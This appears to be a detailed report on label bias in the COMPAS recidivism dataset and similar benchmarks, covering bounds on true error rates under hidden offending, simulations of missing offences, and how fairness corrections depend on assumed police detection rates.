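Researchers have no victim survey, self-reported offences or other independent measure of crime for the people in the COMPAS file, so they infer the size of the data's label bias, and even its direction, from studies of other people and places. The 16-state study of violent arrests left out Florida, and the drug arrest data come from Seattle in an earlier decade. The study of Lyft drivers took place in Florida, but it covered speeding tickets, which ProPublica did not count as recidivism.

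The offences each label counts give some indication of the direction of its bias. If drug enforcement in Broward County resembled the national pattern, the label for any rearrest probably missed White drug offenders more often than Black ones. If the county resembled the 16 states, the violent label may have missed Black offenders more often. Nobody has tested either assumption. Fogliato and colleagues later reanalysed the COMPAS data to see how many hidden offenders it would take to change the findings, but they had to assume the number because they could not count them.

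### From a news story to a standard test

Fairness researchers widely adopted the COMPAS data because it was free, covered real people, and recorded their race and sex. Bao and colleagues describe how the norms of computer science conferences reinforced its use. Reviewers expect a new method to beat earlier ones on the same data, so leaving out a popular dataset can get a paper rejected. Authors sometimes have less than a week to add an experiment, so they can download a dataset without having time to learn how a county's courts work.

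Two 2022 surveys counted how often researchers used the COMPAS data. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* found it in 81 articles, second only to the Adult income data with 118. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* found it in 166 publications, 51% of those surveyed. The second survey reports Bao and colleagues' objections, but it also advises researchers to consider using at least Adult and COMPAS so that others can compare their results, advice that helps keep a benchmark in use after its faults are well known.

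COMPAS is still among the most popular datasets in more recent surveys. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) lists 30 uses of COMPAS, compared with 48 of Adult and 37 of the German credit data. These surveys cover different parts of the literature, so their counts don't show whether use of COMPAS is rising or falling.

Researchers have also begun to test language models on the file by turning each defendant's record into a few lines of text and asking the model for a prediction. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) does this with race and sex removed, to test corrections for models accessible only through a company's servers. It describes the task as predicting whether an individual will reoffend, although the label records arrests.

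### What a better score on the benchmark means

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, compared eight established fairness corrections with eight ways of prompting a language model. They trained new models on the defendants' records, or gave the records to a language model, and checked the predictions against recorded rearrest. Like most studies that use the file as a benchmark, theirs did not evaluate the COMPAS scores. The table gives some of their results for race, with gaps in percentage points.

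| Method | Accuracy | Gap in share rated high risk | Gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models, no correction | 65% | 29 | 24 |
| Adjusting the correlation between race and outcome in the training data | 64% | 8 | 6 |
| Changing finished predictions to equalise error rates | 61% | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 64% | 61 | 78 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with 16 examples chosen for fairness and accuracy | 60% | 11 | 19 |

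The last column shows what this report calls a gap in false positive rates. Li and colleagues call it a gap in true positive rates because they treat "no recidivism" as the positive outcome. GPT-4o-mini is a small and dated model. The researchers tested stronger models, including GPT-5, only on the Adult data, so the 78-point gap may not apply to current models.

Adjusting the predictions after the model had made them reduced the gap in false positive rates from 24 percentage points to 2, and the gap in the share of people rated high risk from 29 points to 2. The reduction in the high-risk gap is real regardless of which offenses the police missed. The reduction in the false positive gap is certain only for people without a recorded arrest, some of whom may have offended.

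This can lead researchers to choose the wrong method. Suppose, for example, that hidden offenders make up 10% of the Black defendants with no new arrest and 25% of the White ones. Methods A and B both flag 60% of offenders in each group, including the hidden ones.

| | Recorded false positive rate, Black | Recorded false positive rate, White | True rate, Black | True rate, White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
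| Method A | 30% | 30% | 27% | 20% |
| Method B | 24% | 30% | 20% | 20% |

B is fair, and A flags more of the Black defendants who did nothing, but on the benchmark A looks perfectly fair and B has a gap of six points. If we swap the shares of hidden offenders, the true rates for Black and White defendants become 20% and 27% under A, and 12% and 27% under B. A is then the fairer method, though neither is fair. The test data look the same in both cases, so a researcher can't use them to choose a method.

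Small differences on the benchmark would be hard to interpret even with perfect labels. Li and colleagues used 6,172 defendants, the same number as in ProPublica's smaller, uncorrected file, and set aside 20% of them for testing. The test set therefore has only about 260 White defendants without a new arrest, and chance alone can easily move the gap in false positive rates by about four points from one random split to the next. They averaged over three splits, which reduces this noise but does not remove it, so a difference of a point or two between methods may be due to chance.

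Measured unfairness also depends on the make-up of the test data. Li and colleagues found that earlier studies of language models often used test sets with equal numbers from each group and each outcome. On the Adult data, switching from such a balanced test set to a realistic one increased three measures of unfairness by 36% to 138%. Balancing the COMPAS data in the same way would give Black and White defendants equal recorded rearrest rates. This would remove the difference that makes fairness measures conflict, but it would not change any defendant's label.

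### The case against COMPAS as a benchmark

Bao and colleagues argue that results on COMPAS are a poor guide to real outcomes, even apart from the errors in the data. A risk score affects a defendant only through what officials do with it. Judges often ignore a tool's recommendation, and some studies suggest that they depart from it more often for Black defendants. Counties also decide how to act on a score. Across different tools, people rated "high risk" had predicted chances of rearrest ranging from 10% to 42%. Under the guidelines for the Public Safety Assessment, courts should never use it to recommend detention, but Cook County, Illinois, did so for people with the highest scores. Equalising false positive rates in the dataset therefore may not change who goes to jail.

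Researchers who treat the COMPAS data as a generic test can misunderstand what its labels mean. One reviewer for leading conferences several times saw papers treat a high-risk rating as the outcome a defendant would want, because "high risk" was the positive label in the data. Other papers treat being granted bail as good news for the defendant, although many people stay in jail because they can't afford to pay it.

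Bao and colleagues also warn against adding artificial errors to data like these and treating the original labels as correct. The 2025 experiment with flipped labels did this with COMPAS, even though its paper cites Bao and colleagues as evidence that policing biases crime data.

### What can be said for the benchmark

A benchmark can be useful even if it describes the world poorly. If a researcher claims that an algorithm equalises error rates between two groups with little loss of accuracy, others can check the claim on any dataset with two groups and a yes-or-no label. Because the COMPAS data is public, they can also repeat each other's work, which they can't do with confidential court data. Bao and colleagues' points about judges and bail don't undermine this use.

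But this defence applies only to claims about predicting the recorded label. It doesn't support the conclusion that a method would treat innocent defendants more equally, and in the example above the method that did so came second. It also gives no particular reason to use criminal records. If the meaning of the label doesn't matter, data on income or employment would work as well, without the risk that readers mistake the result for a finding about courts.

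A stronger reply is that the user may want to predict arrest itself, as when a county plans how many jail beds it will need. Rearrest is then the true label, and error rates calculated from the file are correct, except where the file's other faults distort them.

This reply doesn't work for decisions about release, Broward County's main use of the scores. Northpointe's guide for practitioners says that the score predicts a new misdemeanour or felony "offense" within two years, although the company measured success by arrests. American courts have accepted few reasons for detaining people before trial, and Bao and colleagues identify the main ones as preventing flight and violent crime. Detaining someone because they might be arrested for an expired licence serves neither purpose. A tool that gives someone a higher score because officers patrol their street more may predict arrest correctly,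 but heavier patrols are a poor reason to keep that person in jail.

### Communities and Crime

Communities and Crime, another common benchmark, also uses police records, but each of its 1,994 rows describes an American community, with 127 attributes, according to *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023). Researchers usually train a model to predict whether a community's rate of violent crime is high or low, then compare the model's errors between mostly White communities and others. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) lists 16 papers that used it, the earliest from 2010, so fairness researchers were using it well before COMPAS. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* found it in 26 articles.

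The label comes from crimes known to the police, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone was arrested. This removes one source of error, the low arrest rates for violence in cities such as Memphis and Detroit. The label still depends on whether victims called the police and whether officers recorded what the victims said. It covers only violent crime, so extra drug arrests don't directly affect it.

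In the version used in the 2025 experiment with flipped labels, 73% of mostly White communities have a low recorded rate of violent crime, compared with 18% of other communities. National surveys suggest that Black victims report violence at least as often as White victims. If so, differences in reporting may exaggerate this gap slightly but seem unlikely to explain most of it. If police in some places dismissed more complaints from Black residents, the records would understate the gap. Nobody can tell from the file alone how accurate the recorded gap is, so the results of a method that equalises error rates across these communities have the same uncertainty as results on COMPAS.

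### Possible replacements

In *Data-Centric Factors in Algorithmic Fairness*, Li, Goel and Ash (2022) built a much larger dataset from Wisconsin court records. It covers about 1.5 million criminal cases from 2000 to 2018 and includes the defendant's race, prior cases, type of offence and neighbourhood. The label is whether the court records show another offence within two years. The dataset is large enough to study one type of crime at a time, or to train a model on early years and test it on later ones. When Li, Goel and Ash varied the data in these ways, fairness measures often changed even though accuracy did not.

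The Wisconsin data improve on COMPAS in several respects, but the label still misses people who offend again without being caught, because they have no new court case. It can also miss people whom the police arrested but prosecutors did not charge. About a quarter of the cases are criminal traffic offences, which officers mostly discover themselves. Li, Goel and Ash dropped cases with sentences of more than 180 days because they could not properly observe the outcome for people in prison. Like ProPublica, they linked records by name and date of birth.

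Researchers who only want to compare algorithms can avoid police records. Ding and colleagues used US census data to build five datasets on income, employment, health coverage, commuting and housing. The labels in these datasets may have errors, but unequal policing doesn't cause them directly. However, researchers can learn little about courts from a result about commuting times.

Bao and colleagues recommend well-designed simulations when a paper doesn't need real data. In a simulation, the researcher decides who offends and whom the police catch, and so can compare a method's results on the recorded and true labels. Of these alternatives, only simulation directly tests whether a correction works despite label bias. The result depends on the detection rates the researcher chose, so a convincing study would have to try many, including some where the police miss more Black offenders and some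 where they miss more White offenders. Artificial data made to resemble the COMPAS file would not help, because they would copy its recorded labels.

Researchers could also collect a better label. Criminologists sometimes ask people about offences that never led to an arrest, and Bao and colleagues cite evidence that this improves the measurement of violence and other crime. Such interviews are slow and expensive, and people may refuse to take part or hide what they did. Court records of missed hearings would avoid the bias from unequal patrols. But researchers often describe a missed hearing as flight, when many people miss one because of work, transport or a scheduling problem. These difficulties are more common among poorer defendants, so labelling every missed hearing as flight would introduce another label bias.

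## Estimating how far hidden offences could change the findings

Researchers can't count the hidden offenders in the COMPAS data, but they can calculate how many it would take to change a conclusion, as Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova did in 2020. In 2023, Zilka and colleagues instead used surveys to estimate how many offences were missing from police records, then added simulated offences to people's histories.

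### Bounds on the true error rates

In the 2020 paper, Fogliato and colleagues use sensitivity analysis, a technique from research on cause and effect. They work out what would follow from different values of an unknown quantity, α, which is the number of White defendants who offended but have no new arrest on record, as a share of all White defendants. To keep the algebra simple, they assume that the Black defendants' labels are correct and that there are no wrongful arrests, so α is in effect the extra share of hidden offenders among White defendants compared with Black defendants.

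Choosing a value for α sets the number of hidden offenders, but not how the tool rated them. The true error rates depend on both. Divide the White defendants into four groups, each written as a share of the total:

- LN: rated low risk, no new arrest
- HN: rated high risk, no new arrest
- LA: rated low risk, new arrest
- HA: rated high risk, new arrest

As long as α is no larger than LN or HN, the true rates must lie within these bounds:

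(HN − α) / (LN + HN − α) ≤ FPR* ≤ HN / (LN + HN − α)

LA / (LA + HA + α) ≤ FNR* ≤ (LA + α) / (LA + HA + α)

HA / (HN + HA) ≤ PPV* ≤ (HA + α) / (HN + HA)

The bounds come from two extreme cases. In one, the tool rated every hidden offender high risk. Those ratings had looked like false alarms but were correct, so both error rates are at their lowest and the positive predictive value is at its highest. In the other, the tool rated every hidden offender low risk. It missed all of them, and its false alarms are divided by a smaller number of real non-offenders, so both error rates are at their highest.

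Neither extreme is likely, though arrest data alone can't rule either one out. In simulations where the chance of getting caught rose or fell with a person's risk, the hidden offenders were spread across the range of scores.

### COMPAS if both groups offended equally

In ProPublica's file, 39% of White defendants and 51% of Black defendants have a new arrest. Setting α to 0.12 closes that gap. At that value, 296 of the 1,488 White defendants with no new arrest would be hidden offenders, bringing the number of White defendants with either a new arrest or a hidden offence to 1,262 out of 2,454, or 51%.

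The table applies the formulas to these counts. "Flagged" means that COMPAS gave a medium or high score.

| | False positive rate | False negative rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants, as recorded | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| White, if COMPAS flagged none of the 296 | 29% | 60% | 59% |
| White, if it flagged 69 of them | 23% | 55% | 67% |
| White, if it flagged 155 of them | 16% | 48% | 77% |
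| White, if it flagged all 296 | 4% | 37% | 94% |
| Black defendants, as recorded | 45% | 28% | 63% |

The White false positive rate never gets above 29%, so it stays at least 16 percentage points below the Black rate. The White false negative rate never gets below 37%, so it stays at least about nine points above the Black rate. The two gaps can't both be at their smallest at the same time. When the false positive gap is smallest, the false negative gap is 32 points, compared with 20 in the records.

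The two middle rows are more realistic than the extremes. If COMPAS flagged hidden offenders as often as everyone else with no new arrest (23%), it flagged 69 of them. If it flagged them as often as the offenders whom police caught (52%), it flagged 155. For any number between 69 and 155, both gaps are at least as wide as ProPublica reported.

Fogliato and colleagues prove that, for any α, counting hidden White offenders could narrow one of ProPublica's gaps only by widening the other. Narrowing both would require COMPAS to flag fewer than 23% of these offenders and also more than 52% of them, which is impossible.

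The positive predictive value is less stable. If COMPAS flagged more than about 33 of the 296 hidden offenders, flagged White defendants would be more likely to offend than flagged Black defendants, and Northpointe's main defence of the tool would fail.

### Do unequal error rates only reflect unequal rearrest rates?

In the calculation above, COMPAS's error rates still differ between Black and White defendants when both groups are assumed to offend at the same rate. This contradicts one popular reading of the impossibility theorems, that the gaps are a mathematical consequence of different rearrest rates alone and would disappear if the two groups offended equally.

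The shares of people flagged explain why. COMPAS flagged 59% of Black defendants and 35% of White defendants. If p is the share of a group that offends, then:

share flagged = p × TPR* + (1 − p) × FPR*

If the two groups had the same offending rate p and the same two error rates, the same share of each group would be flagged. The shares differ by 24 points, so if offending were equal, at least one error rate would have to differ. The theorems don't show that COMPAS would pass every fairness measure if offending were equal.

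A defender of the tool could reasonably object that this keeps the scores fixed while changing who offended. If police had caught more White offenders, those people would also have longer criminal records, and COMPAS would have given them higher scores. The objection addresses how the gap arose, but it doesn't help the defendants whom the county scored using the records it had. It also suggests that hidden offences distort the scores themselves, which is the problem Zilka and colleagues study.

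The result also doesn't show that the two groups offended at equal rates. If Black defendants in Broward County really offended more often, that may explain some of the difference in error rates.

### If police missed Black offenders too

The bounds apply to each group separately, so they still hold when both groups have hidden offenders, but the comparison between groups becomes less certain. If 60% of each group had offended, there would be 506 hidden White offenders and 317 hidden Black ones. The White false positive rate could then be as high as 36% and the Black rate as low as 33%, so the false positive gap could close. That would require COMPAS to have flagged nearly all the hidden Black offenders and hardly any of the hidden White ones, and the false negative gap would then be around 40 points.

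The police could also have missed Black offenders more often than White ones. Suppose the White labels are correct and every Black offender was equally likely to be detected. The false positive gap would close if police had missed about 790 Black offenders, or 29% of all Black offenders. In Fogliato and colleagues' 16-state study of violent crime, the detection rate for Black offenders was lower than the White rate by a similar proportion. However, 73% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants would then have offended, and the false negative gap would be unchanged. The sign of α therefore matters as much as its size, and the evidence for a positive α comes mostly from drug offences.

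The error Barenstein found in ProPublica's file makes little difference to the main result. With the corrected rearrest rates of 43% for Black defendants and 30% for White defendants, an α of about 0.13 would equalise offending. The highest possible White false positive rate is still about 29%, and the lowest possible White false negative rate is about 33%, still above the Black rate.

### How few hidden offenders it takes to fail a calibration test

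Fewer hidden offenders would be needed to overturn the finding that COMPAS is calibrated than to overturn the gaps in its error rates. COMPAS passes the usual calibration test on the recorded labels, because race doesn't help to predict rearrest once the score is known. Fogliato and colleagues found that it could fail if 4% of White defendants had reoffended without being rearrested, depending on those defendants' scores, and that at 7% it might fail whatever their scores were.

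They also used a chi-squared test, which compares the groups separately at each score. COMPAS passed comfortably on the recorded labels (p = 0.49), but 20 hidden White offenders would make it fail if they all had a score of 8. The two groups' rearrest rates differed most at that score, and counting more White defendants as offenders would widen the difference. When the researchers limited hidden offenders at each score to a tenth of the recorded ones, it took 30 hidden offenders, with scores of 6, 7 and 8, to make COMPAS fail.

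These numbers are small compared with the more than 2,000 White defendants in the data, but they assume that the hidden offenders are distributed across the scores in the most damaging way. The same number spread evenly across the scores would have less effect. Statistically significant miscalibration may also be too small to matter to a court.

The bounds on the AUC, which measures how well the tool ranks people, are too wide to be very useful. The recorded AUC is about 0.69 in both groups. With an α of 0.05, the true AUC for the White group could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76. With an α of 0.12, the range is 0.51 to 0.84, and an AUC of 0.51 is barely better than guessing.

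### Pennsylvania

The same method can show that apparent miscalibration might come from the labels. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission reported that its risk assessment tool seemed to overestimate the risk of White offenders. Fogliato and colleagues didn't have the tool, so they built their own from the commission's records of people sentenced between 2004 and 2006. Their tool had the same fault, with White offenders rearrested less often than Black offenders who had the same score.

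An α of about 0.03 would be enough to remove the difference. In the chi-squared test, this took at least 1,001 hidden offenders among 31,607 White people, of whom 13,552 had a recorded rearrest. Police would have had to miss only 6.9% of the White people who reoffended. Of the 1,001 hidden offenders, 879 would need to have scores in the top half of the range. If α were well above 0.03, the tool might underestimate White people's risk instead.

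The records suggest that the tool overestimates White risk relative to Black risk. The obvious fix is to lower White offenders' scores, which would widen the racial gap in how courts treat people. If police caught White offenders slightly less often, this fix would correct an error that didn't exist. But 1,001 hidden offenders is the minimum needed to explain the apparent error, and that number is enough only if they have the right scores. If police instead missed Black offenders more often, the overestimate would be larger than the records suggest.

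### Trying to estimate α from the arrest data

Under strong assumptions, researchers can estimate the detection rate from arrest data. If the detection rate d is the same for everyone in a group, and some members have characteristics that make them certain to offend, the police would arrest a share d of those members. The highest arrest probability in the group would therefore equal d.

Fogliato and colleagues tried this on COMPAS with four kinds of model. They estimated that police missed 12% to 18% of offenders among White defendants and 7% to 12% among Black defendants. A related method, which assumes that a person's characteristics fully determine whether they will offend, gave about 55% for White defendants and 43% for Black defendants. The researchers don't trust either set of estimates. The models predicted correctly for only 66% of people, and no combination of age, sex and past charges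 makes a new offence certain. The methods therefore count ordinary unpredictability as missed arrests.

### Testing other assumptions by computer

Deriving bounds by hand is slow because each new assumption needs new algebra. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues automated the process in *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024). A researcher describes how the recorded label could differ from the true one and sets a limit on the share of wrong labels. A program then searches for the highest and lowest values of a fairness measure that fit the data.

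The program reproduced the 2020 bounds for COMPAS. When Fawkes and colleagues then assumed that detection did not depend on a person's characteristics, the false negative rate became exact and the other ranges narrowed sharply. They got different bounds again when they assumed that every wrong label came from a false accusation rather than a missed offence. They warn that a narrow range based on an unrealistic assumption can create false confidence, and recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible.

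They also tested models on 14 fairness datasets. Measures based on positive predictive value were the most fragile, error rates were less so, and demographic parity was the most robust. The COMPAS table above shows the same pattern, with a range of 35 points for positive predictive value and about 25 for each error rate. On the Adult income data, mislabelling 5% of people and leaving 5% of the population out of the sample were together enough to raise the worst-case gap in error rates to its maximum possible value.

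### What surveys can say about missing offences

Sensitivity analysis shows what would follow from a given α, but choosing a plausible value requires outside evidence. Victim surveys can supply some of it for violent crime. *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues, 2023) used 11,145 incidents from the National Crime Victimization Survey to estimate how the chance that a crime was reported to police varied with the type of crime, the people involved, any injury or weapon, and other details. It then gave each crime in police records a weight based on that chance. For example, if victims report a certain kind of assault a quarter of the time, each recorded assault of that kind counts as four.

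By one estimate, about half of violent offences become known to police and one in five ends in an arrest. Crimes by Black offenders were slightly more likely to be reported but less likely to lead to an arrest. After adjusting for the details of the crime and for unreported offences, the racial gap in arrests was close to zero for assault. For robbery, White offenders were still more likely to be arrested. These results give little support for a positive α when the label is violent rearrest.

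The method assumes that police record every crime they hear about, and that crimes in the places that supply police records are as likely to be reported to police as similar crimes in the survey. Some older studies questioned offenders instead of using police records. According to Fogliato and colleagues, interviews with jail inmates in the 1970s and a later study of serious juvenile offenders found no racial difference in the chance of arrest.

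For drug offences, estimates of racial disparity in enforcement depend heavily on which survey question is used to measure offending. In *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US*, Butcher, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) calculated enforcement rates by dividing marijuana incidents in police records by offending estimated from the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, in which people report their own drug use. When they measured offending by days of use, the enforcement rate for Black people was more than twice the White rate in 1,494 of 2,083 counties. When they counted only days on which people bought marijuana in public, that was true in 574 counties, and the Black rate was less than 80% of the White rate in 372.

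Buying in public helps to explain the gap, but it doesn't make the labels more accurate. If the true label is whether a person possessed marijuana, someone who bought it from a friend at home should also count as an offender, so days of use are the better guide to who offended. The wide variation between counties is a bigger problem when applying a national figure to one place.

### Adding simulated offences to real records

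Zilka and colleagues used both national surveys to ask whether risk assessment tools give the same score to Black and White people who have offended equally. They took a random sample of 10,000 people from Harris County, Texas, court records from 1992 to 2012 and calculated four scores for each person: the Public Safety Assessment's scores for any new arrest and for a new violent arrest, the score from Virginia's pretrial tool, and the score from a British scale that predicts reconviction. None of the four uses race as an input.

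The baseline comparison matched Black and White people of the same sex and age band who had similar numbers of arrests for each type of offence. The gaps in their scores were small. But if police catch Black offenders more often than White offenders, this comparison pairs Black people with White people who have offended more, which can hide a gap between people who have offended equally.

To match people on offences instead, Zilka and colleagues first estimated arrest rates by race, sex and age. They used the drug survey for drug offences and drunk driving, and the victim survey for violence and property crime. They then divided the number of arrests by the arrest rate to get the number of offences. Some of those offences were the work of people who had never been arrested and so were not in the records. The number left to assign is:

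missing offences = λ × (arrests / arrest rate) − arrests

where λ is the share of offences committed by people in the records. Suppose a group of 100 people has 60 arrests for drug use, the arrest rate is 3% and λ is 0.5. The estimated total is 2,000 offences, of which people in the records committed 1,000. Subtracting the 60 that led to arrest leaves 940 to assign.

The researchers assigned these offences at random, with a higher chance for people who had more arrests for the same type of crime. Each person's weight was:

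missing offences per person in the group + ω × the person's own arrests

With ω set to 1, someone in the example with two drug arrests has a weight of 11.4, compared with 9.4 for someone with none, so past arrests make little difference. They matter much more for an offence with a high arrest rate. If the group had 60 robbery arrests and an arrest rate of 30%, only 40 robberies would be missing, and a person with two arrests would be six times as likely to be assigned each missing robbery as a person with none. Only arrests within a rolling ten-year window counted, so that an arrest at 18 would not affect simulated offences at 40.

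Finally, they matched people on recorded and simulated offences together and compared their scores again. The table shows how much higher Black people's scores were than White people's on average, as a percentage of each tool's range.

| Tool | Matched on arrests | Matched on offences |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.11 | 7.12 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.88 | 4.65 |
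| British reconviction scale | 0.54 | 4.47 |
| Virginia pretrial tool | 2.76 | 10.72 |

On the Public Safety Assessment's scale of 1 to 6, a gap of 7.12 points is a little over a third of one step. That is modest for an individual, but over six times the gap in the arrest records. Zilka and colleagues think drug and drunk-driving arrests probably explain why the score for any new arrest changed more than the score for a new violent arrest. The gap in the score for any new arrest also grew more for men than for women, in line with the larger racial differences in men's arrest rates.

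### How far to trust the simulated gap

The Black–White gap still increased when the researchers varied λ from 0.3 to 1 and ω from 1 to 10, changed the time window, grouped the offence counts differently, and estimated the arrest rates in another way. The choice of tool affected the gap more than λ or ω did. When they multiplied the Black arrest rates by five, the gap for the Public Safety Assessment's score for any new arrest doubled to 14.20 points.

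However, they tested only larger racial differences in arrest rates, because they reasoned that smaller ones would not increase the harm. The true difference in Harris County could be smaller than the national one. After adjusting for how people drove, Cai and colleagues found fewer speeding stops in mostly non-White areas of Houston, the county's largest city, than in White ones. The simulation didn't include speeding, but this result is a reason to be careful about applying national rates to Harris County.

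The comparison between Hispanic and non-Hispanic White people was inconclusive. The gaps were all below one point when people were matched on offences, and some were smaller than before. They changed a lot with λ and ω. The victim survey had too few Hispanic offenders for separate arrest rates, so the researchers used the White rates for violence and property crime, which assumes the two groups' rates were the same. Hispanic ethnicity in the database was also inferred from people's names, in a county where about 40% of residents are Hispanic.

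The survey data are another weakness, because people may hide drug use or arrests, and household surveys miss many people who are in jail or homeless. The drug survey's arrest rate is also the share of users who were arrested. Dividing by it gives something closer to the number of users than the number of offences, so a year of frequent drug use may count about as much as a single robbery.

The values used for λ are another problem. For the main results, the researchers set λ to 1, which assigns every missing offence to someone already in the records. In one check, they estimated λ for drug offences as the share of people with an arrest who had offended in the past year, which is different from the share of offences committed by people with an arrest. For violence and property crime they used rearrest rates, which brings uneven policing back into the calculation. No public data exist for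 estimating ω, and one value is unlikely to suit every offence and every group.

Some errors probably work in the opposite direction. Victims don't mention every crime in surveys, so the simulation may leave out offences. The direction of the Black–White result seems fairly secure for tools that count drug arrests, as long as Harris County's drug enforcement resembles the national pattern. The size of the gap is much less certain.

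### Choosing between a range and a single figure

The 2020 bounds require few assumptions about which White defendants were hidden offenders, so a critic can dispute little besides α and the treatment of Black defendants' labels. However, the resulting range can be too wide to support any conclusion, as with the AUC. Zilka and colleagues give a figure in scale points, which is easier for a court to use, but someone who rejects the survey arrest rates or the way they assigned offences has no reason to accept it. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues took an intermediate approach, simulating offending under many values of one assumption and reporting how the result changed.

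The two methods also measure different things. The bounds concern whether people offended after COMPAS scored them, so they apply to error rates and calibration. The simulation concerns past offences and measures whether people with similar histories get similar scores. A seven-point gap in the simulation can't be converted into a gap in false positive rates, and it is evidence of unfairness only if people with the same offending history, age and sex are about equally likely to offend again.

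Researchers could use surveys to choose a plausible range for α and then calculate the bounds. They would need per-person detection rates for the offences that the label counts, in the place where a court uses the tool. Knowing how hidden offenders score would also help, since that determines which error-rate gap grows. Long-term studies that record both adults' offending and their arrests could supply this information, but field studies of risk assessment tools rarely even discuss distortions in their data, according to *Man and machine*.

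## What fairness corrections can and cannot repair

Arrest records alone can't separate unequal policing from real differences in offending, as the earlier example of two districts showed. Correcting a model therefore requires choosing between explanations that fit the same data. Suppose 30% of one group and 20% of another have a new arrest. If the police catch 75% of offenders in the first group and 50% in the second, then 40% of each group offended. If they catch 75% in both groups, then 40% of the first and 26.7% of the second offended. If they catch 60% in the first and 80% in the second, then 50% of the first and 25% of the second offended, and the records understate the difference. Even if the police never arrest an innocent person, the first group could offend anywhere from 0.3 times to five times as often as the second.

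Each explanation calls for a different repair. A court might supervise anyone with at least a 40% chance of offending, and a model might give two people, one from each group, a 25% chance of arrest. If the detection rate is 75% for the first group and 50% for the second, their chances of offending are 33% and 50%, so the court should supervise only the second person. If both rates are 75%, both chances are 33% and the court should supervise neither. If the rates are 60% and 80%, the chances are 42% and 31%, and the court should supervise only the first person. Drug arrests may resemble the first case, with White defendants as the second group. Robbery arrests may resemble the last, with Black defendants as the first group.

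Every correction method puts an assumption in place of the missing detection rates. The methods differ mainly in what they assume.

### Requiring equal true positive rates

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, found conditions under which a fairness constraint makes a model more accurate. In their setting, one group has accurate labels, while some of the other group's positive cases are missing from the data or wrongly labelled negative. They prove that minimizing errors on these biased data, while requiring equal true positive rates, can produce the rule that is most accurate on the true labels.

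In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 people each include 400 people under 25. In both groups, 80% of the under-25s and 20% of the older people offend, so each has 440 offenders. The police arrest every offender in the heavily policed group but only half of those in the lightly policed group, regardless of age. The best rule flags everyone under 25. But only 40% of the under-25s in the lightly policed group have an arrest, so a model trained to minimize errors against arrest records flags nobody there.

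| Requirement in training | Whom the model flags | Accuracy on the records | True accuracy if half the lightly policed group's offenders are hidden | True accuracy if the records are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Under-25s in the heavily policed group | 79% | 68% | 79% |
| Equal true positive rates | Under-25s in both groups | 75% | 80% | 75% |
| Equal true and false positive rates | Under-25s in the lightly policed group; 92% of under-25s and 21% of older people in the other | 70% | 75% | 70% |

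The constraint works because missed arrests do not change the true positive rate when the police are equally likely to catch every offender in a group. Flagging all under-25s correctly flags 73% of recorded offenders in both groups, so the constraint allows the best rule. Flagging nobody in either group would also satisfy the constraint, but would make 660 errors against the recorded data instead of 500.

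The last column gives the results if the lightly policed group really offends half as often. The records and the trained model are the same, but the constraint now lowers true accuracy from 79% to 75%. A developer can't tell from the data which column applies. The theorem assumes that the most accurate rule already has equal true positive rates, and whether it does depends on actual offending.

Blum and Stangl also require that the labels not be too noisy and that the group with accurate labels be large enough. In the example, with groups of equal size, the police have to catch more than a quarter of offenders in the lightly policed group. If they catch less than a quarter, the extra recorded errors in the lightly policed group outweigh the gains in the other group, and the model flags nobody in either.

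According to Blum and Stangl, other fairness constraints don't recover the best rule under such broad conditions. Equalized odds, which requires equal true and false positive rates, fails in the example because hidden offenders raise the recorded false positive rate to 31% in the lightly policed group, compared with 14% in the other. Demographic parity happens to work there because the best rule flags 40% of each group. It would fail if half of the lightly policed group's offenders were missing from the dataset altogether, because the best rule would then flag only 31% of those left in that group.

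*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution and any type of model, provided that the best available model is fair on the true labels and some further conditions hold. A developer still has to know something about the true labels to rely on the theorem.

The correction may also fail to do what its supporters expect. If the hidden offenders are mostly White drug users, requiring equal true positive rates makes the model flag more White defendants. In the example, it removes no one in the heavily policed group from the high-risk list.

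### Reweighting the training data

A different approach keeps every label but changes how much each one counts. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that an unbiased label exists and that the recorded label departs from it in a particular way:

P(Y* = y | x) ∝ P(Y = y | x) × exp(Σₖ λₖcₖ(x, y))

Each cₖ stands for a fairness requirement, such as rating an equal share of each group high risk, and λₖ sets the size of the correction. The exponential term becomes the weight of a training example. Jiang and Nachum prove that training on the weighted examples is equivalent to training on the true labels, apart from a slight change in the mix of people. The developer adjusts the λs until the model meets the fairness requirements.

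To equalize the groups with recorded rates of 30% and 20%, a developer could give each arrest in the second group a weight of 1.71, which raises its rate to 30%. But if 40% of each group offended, the correct weights would be 1.56 in the first group and 2.67 in the second. Both sets of weights satisfy the fairness requirement, so the developer can't use it to determine which set is right.

Missed arrests also don't fit the formula well, so the theorem, though correct, may not describe the kind of bias in police records. When the requirement is demographic parity, the formula gives every arrest in a group the same weight. In the example with two age groups, an arrest in the lightly policed group should count 6 times for an under-25 and 2.25 times for an older person. A single weight of about 3.4 gets the group's average right, but the model then predicts that 69% of under-25s and 27% of older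 people offend, when the true figures are 80% and 20%.

### Training with assumed error rates

If developers know the detection rate, they can build it into the loss, the penalty a model receives for each prediction during training. The supplement to the 2020 paper by Fogliato and colleagues gives a standard version. Without wrongful arrests, the penalty for a person with an arrest becomes:

[loss if an offender − (1 − d) × loss if not an offender] / d

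If the developer assumes that half of offenders are arrested (d = 0.5), each arrest counts as two offenders and reduces the count of non-offenders by one. A group with 200 arrests among 1,000 people then counts as 400 offenders and 600 non-offenders. If the developer assumes that d is 0.75, the same group counts as 267 and 733. Training works with either value, and the developer can't detect a wrong choice from the model's predictions on the records.

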